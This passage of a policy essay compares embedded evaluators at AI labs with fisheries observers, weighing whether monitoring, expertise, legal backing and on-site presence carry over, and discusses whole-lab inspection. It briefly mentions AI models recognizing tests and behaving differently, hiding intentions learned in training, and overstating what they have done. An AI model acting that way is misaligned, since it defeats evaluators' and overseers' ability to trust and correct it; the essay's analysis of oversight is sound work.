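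Companies already answer some findings voluntarily. METR criticized the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It also published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the update described. METR told readers to rely on the original review, which covered the report as Anthropic first wrote it. Publishing both versions lets readers see what changed, so a company can't correct a report and appear never to have made the mistake.

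White's statement that Anthropic "broadly" agreed with METR's November conclusions is much less specific. Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks METR's report shows that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. To answer usefully, Anthropic would say whether it agrees with her, what evidence would settle the matter, and which safeguards it will add if she is right. It could do this without revealing any training methods.

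US transport safety provides a model for such a duty. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, sends the Secretary of Transportation a recommendation, the Secretary has 90 days to say whether the department will adopt it and to explain any refusal. The Board can't order anyone to follow its recommendations, but it publicly rates the response as acceptable or unacceptable, which can make a refusal hard to overlook.

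An AI company could agree to answer each numbered finding within 30 days and let the evaluator publish a rating of the answer. If the company responded with polite boilerplate, the evaluator could rate the answer unacceptable. The evaluator should require answers only to its most important findings, perhaps ten per report. Alaska's observers had to report so many kinds of violation that the enforcement office couldn't deal with them all. A company that received 300 findings could also answer 290 trivial ones and claim to have addressed nearly everything.

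## Where the comparison with fishing breaks down

Using fisheries evidence to design embedded evaluation assumes that an evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI is in much the same position as an observer on a trawler. That assumption consists of five premises, all of them roughly true at sea:

1. The watched party knows when a monitor is present and gains by changing what it does.
2. Monitors can count what matters and compare it across many similar units.
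3. The monitor understands what they see.
4. A public authority ashore assigns monitors, protects them and punishes violations.
5. A monitor who lives aboard learns things that periodic audits and reports would miss.

Even if one premise fails at AI developers, some of the fisheries evidence can still be useful. For example, the tests for an observer effect would work without a government, though they need many similar trips. Random assignment would work even if every trip were different, as long as someone had the power to impose it.

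### Premise 1: The company knows and gains

A captain always knows whether an observer is aboard and can change how the whole vessel fishes with one order. An AI company has far more people and less control over what each of them does. Most of Anthropic's staff will never meet METR's six people, and many of the records evaluators read were written before they arrived. Some employees probably want the evaluators to find problems. In July, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026).

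Evaluators also can't punish anyone. In the eastern Pacific, captains took more care to release dolphins when the observer's records could lead to prosecution. If AI companies react the same way, they will probably change their behavior less for METR than they would for a government inspector.

But the companies have a lot to gain from a good report. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to sell shares to the public, and an alarming finding could lower the share price. Managers know when evaluators are coming and negotiate what the evaluators will see. The premise therefore holds well for managers and less well for an engineer closing alerts. Nobody has measured how much either group changes its behavior, though comparing teams before, during and after a visit would be a start. If a law attaches penalties to evaluators' findings, the effect will probably grow.

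Unlike fish, AI models may recognize a test and behave differently during it, which makes them harder to monitor, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Premise 2: Monitors can count and compare

Fisheries scientists mostly want totals. A cod stock loses the same amount whether one trawler discards ten tonnes or ten trawlers discard one tonne each, so scientists can estimate the loss by multiplying an accurate average per trip by the number of trips. The worst risks from AI don't add up like this. If one developer loses control of a model, it won't help that the industry's average conduct was good.

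There are also too few developers for most statistical comparisons. Suppose three of the six companies that signed the White House Accord had embedded evaluators, and those three had the fewest serious incidents. There are 20 ways to pick three companies out of six, so this would happen by chance one time in 20 if the evaluators made no difference. That is the strongest result this comparison could produce, and the companies that invite evaluators may have been more careful to begin with.

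Fisheries observers rarely meet a new species, but each generation of models can misbehave in ways nobody has a category for, so monitors in AI labs also have to keep revising the list of things they count. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, as saying that sampling random interactions doesn't let evaluators anticipate new problems.

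Comparison is still possible on a smaller scale. Each company has thousands of alerts, code changes and conversations, and evaluators can sample those much as observers sample hauls. Evaluators can also put the same questions to several companies at once. METR did this with four developers in early 2026, in an exercise that assessed each company as a whole instead of a single model. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so it could eventually show whether a company is getting better or worse.

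Having few companies is also an advantage because it makes monitoring all of them practical. Fisheries sample vessels mainly to avoid the cost of watching every one. In 2014, the Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight most important US bank holding companies. Teams of 20 at the accord's six signatories would need 120 people. At $500,000 each, that would cost $60 million a year, which is small compared with what these companies spend on computing. Each team would still see only part of its company's activity, but nobody would have to judge unmonitored companies by the monitored ones.

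The premise therefore holds for everyday faults, such as a model overstating what it has done, and fails for catastrophes.

### Premise 3: The monitor understands what they see

A new fisheries observer can learn to identify the common species in a few weeks, and a cod looks the same on every vessel. An evaluator at an AI lab may have to judge whether the rewards in a training run led a model to hide its intentions, a question that the company's own researchers may not be able to answer.

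Maurice Chiodo, a University of Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team must include an expert for every role on the development team, since nobody else can audit that role. A team of six is unlikely to meet that standard at a company with thousands of staff. Many people with the missing expertise already work for AI developers.

Developers can also try to buy the companies that outside experts work for. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, now one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. If it had accepted, OpenAI would have gained interpretability researchers who would no longer have been available to anyone else.

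A shortage of expertise makes evaluators depend on the people they are assessing. A fisheries observer can weigh a basket of fish without the skipper's help. METR had to ask Anthropic's researchers what some of the company's figures meant, and it might not have noticed if an explanation was wrong. Evaluators can ask two researchers the same question separately, but that won't reveal a mistake they both make.

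But Chiodo's standard is too strict for much of the work. An observer who can't mend a net can still see that its mesh is too fine. Similarly, an evaluator can check whether anyone answered a warning, or whether the company's monitoring covers every place where a model runs, without knowing how to train a frontier model.

Governments supervise other industries in which companies know more than regulators. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, gives aviation, nuclear power and drug safety as examples. He concedes that gaps in expertise and pay can make supervisors too deferential, but thinks governments can attract some talented people by offering them a chance to serve the public and real authority over decisions.

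The supply of outside experts can also grow. METR announced in August that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months. At $500,000 per person, that would pay a staff of 35 for about four years, although METR also needs money for computing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organizations subcontract or form consortia when no single one has all the necessary skills. But more funding can't quickly increase the number of people with experience of frontier training, because they mostly have to gain that experience at a developer. For now, evaluators can judge a company's conduct better than they can judge what its models are able to hide.

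### Premise 4: A public authority stands behind the monitor

No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to admit the evaluators now working there. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, complains that developers gave invited evaluators only six days to investigate an incident, and no government had required even that.

Fisheries authorities have limited power. Few of the violations that Alaska's observers report lead to penalties, and Eritara Kaierua's family never got a finding they could trust about his death. But NMFS can keep sending observers to a vessel even if its owner dislikes them, whereas Anthropic, as Gyges pointed out, could remove METR.

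Scientific observer programs that depend on skippers' invitations, and so stay out of enforcement, are a closer match for the AI monitoring arrangements of 2026. AI evaluators who depend on a lab's invitation may likewise hesitate to look for anything that could get the company punished. They also learn nothing about the companies that never invite them, which may be the worst ones.

Evaluators have tried to set rules of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It calls for developers to refrain from retaliatory lawsuits, and for evaluators to have funding they can count on even after an unflattering report and no other significant business with the company. The letter appeared on September 18, the day Anthropic named Accenture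 as its first partner. Accenture's large Claude business seems to disqualify it under the last condition, but nobody has the power to enforce the letter.

Leicht doubts that Congress will pass a law in time and proposes that the White House instead tell developers it expects them to admit outside evaluators. If something went wrong, an official would call the company's chief executive and tell him to let the evaluators investigate. Leicht thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't risk their stock market listings by suing. He admits that governing this way is objectionable and "not precisely constitutional", but considers it the best option available.

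The companies seem to respond to this kind of pressure, since six of them agreed in December to the administration's deadlines for hiring auditors. But the pressure ends if officials lose interest, whereas a vessel must carry an observer until someone changes the rule.

Wills instead proposes a law that would bar developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to government supervision. Supervisors could demand documents, sit in on meetings, interview staff, delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a license. Observer requirements work in much the same way, because a vessel that refuses a required observer can't legally fish.

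Anthropic says it wants legislation. In the company's letter to Parliament's business committee, White (2026) mentioned that Dario Amodei had published five principles for AI safety laws that week, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. White also refused to give the committee METR's unredacted report, so the company's support for a future authority is weak evidence of how it would treat one. Until a law exists, the premise is false for AI developers, and evaluators have to do without the remedies that depend on it, such as compulsory fees and penalties for intimidation.

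### Premise 5: Living aboard adds something

A fisheries observer has to be on deck because the crew throws the evidence overboard within minutes. Most of the evidence at an AI developer is digital, so someone with the right permissions could read it from another city. A continuous supply of information and the freedom to ask for more may therefore matter much more to evaluators than working on site.

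Some US bank examiners work inside the banks they supervise, while British regulators tend to work from outside, but both supervise continuously. Nuclear inspectors keep offices at power plants because they have physical equipment to inspect. AI is more like banking in this respect. A supervisor could receive weekly reports and automatic data from a developer's monitoring systems, ask questions without notice, meet managers regularly, and study one subject in depth every few months. Work on a model's weights is the only task that would clearly need to happen on the developer's premises, so that nobody has to send the weights elsewhere.

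Periodic audits are a poor substitute for continuous supervision, because AI companies change so quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Suppose auditors visit a company for two weeks in every 13, and a dangerous gap in its monitoring lasts three weeks. If the gap begins at a random time, the chance that it overlaps with a visit is

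(3 + 2) / 13 = 38 percent.

Auditors might find traces of the other gaps in the logs, but too late to prevent any harm. A company that knew the visit dates could make visits even less likely to coincide with a gap. A remote supervisor who received data every day would have a chance to notice each gap.

Leicht still wants a few outsiders inside the company. He imagines them reading OpenAI's Slack, sitting in its cafeteria, looking through logs and asking to talk to executives. He thinks many of the worst risks come from decisions a company makes long before it has anything to release, such as how to set up a training run. Staff discuss those decisions informally, and a supervisor who gets only reports may not know what to ask. Leicht expects a Slack channel would go quiet if government security experts joined it, whereas evaluators such as METR already have a rapport with the safety teams.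 Chiodo also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

The friendships that give evaluators this extra information can also weaken their independence. Chiodo worries about auditors who enjoy the staff's Friday drinks. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called embedding auditors alongside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Leicht replies that capture is a bigger problem while companies can choose whether to be evaluated, and that evaluators could be tougher if a government required their presence. He accepts that some social capture would remain and that the government would have to oversee the evaluators.

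So far there is little evidence that working inside a lab, the equivalent of living aboard a fishing vessel, helps evaluators. METR was already receiving data from Anthropic in August, but Anthropic didn't announce employee-like access until two weeks before the assessment ended, so METR probably got most of its evidence without working on site. Evaluators could settle the question by recording how they first learned of each problem they report. They could work remotely if most of their leads come from documents they requested, but they need to be in the building if many come from casual conversations with staff.

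A company can also get continuous scrutiny from its own auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a team that reports directly to the board and is supposed to have unrestricted access to internal information. Such a team would probably see much more than Apollo's team sees at OpenAI. But because it would answer to the company's board, outsiders would still need an independent evaluator to tell them whether its reports were reliable. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories treat embedded evaluation as a complement to other oversight, such as greater public transparency and wider access for independent researchers.

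### Whole-lab inspection

AI Frontiers proposes a "whole-lab inspection" that would go much further than any current arrangement. It is meant to verify an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. Inspectors from each country would work inside the other's leading AI companies. They could enter offices and data centers, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but they couldn't change anything. AI Frontiers says most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, so inspectors could use existing monitoring systems.

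No team of inspectors could read all this, so AI agents would search it for possible violations. AI Frontiers suggests using either trusted outside agents or the company's own. Using the company's own agents would be a bad choice, like asking a skipper to review the footage from his own vessel's cameras.

AI Frontiers compares its proposal to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted warheads at each other's bases. But counting warheads is easier than deciding whether an experiment is safety research or a forbidden attempt to make models more capable. Inspectors would need the same scarce expertise as evaluators, and two rival governments would have to agree on the inspectors' judgments.

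Trade secrets are another obstacle. AI Frontiers argues that inspectors would make little difference because secrets already leak through espionage and staff who change jobs. That is probably true of the main ideas, but a rival's inspectors could get the details much faster by reading every message. Thieves can also target monitors. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

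Fishing offers a precedent for foreign monitors, since Kaierua, who was from Kiribati, worked on a Taiwanese vessel. But the United States and China can't impose inspectors on each other as easily as a Pacific island state can impose them on a foreign fleet that wants to fish in its waters. AI Frontiers relies on the two countries' shared fear of dangerous AI and on the threat that either could disrupt the other's chip supply.

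Physical presence would matter more here than it does for METR at Anthropic. A government determined to cheat could falsify logs or leave a data center out of them. AI Frontiers therefore proposes comparing chip makers' sales with the computing at declared projects, and using satellite images and electricity records to look for hidden data centers. Inspectors would also have to walk through the declared data centers and check that the chips were there.
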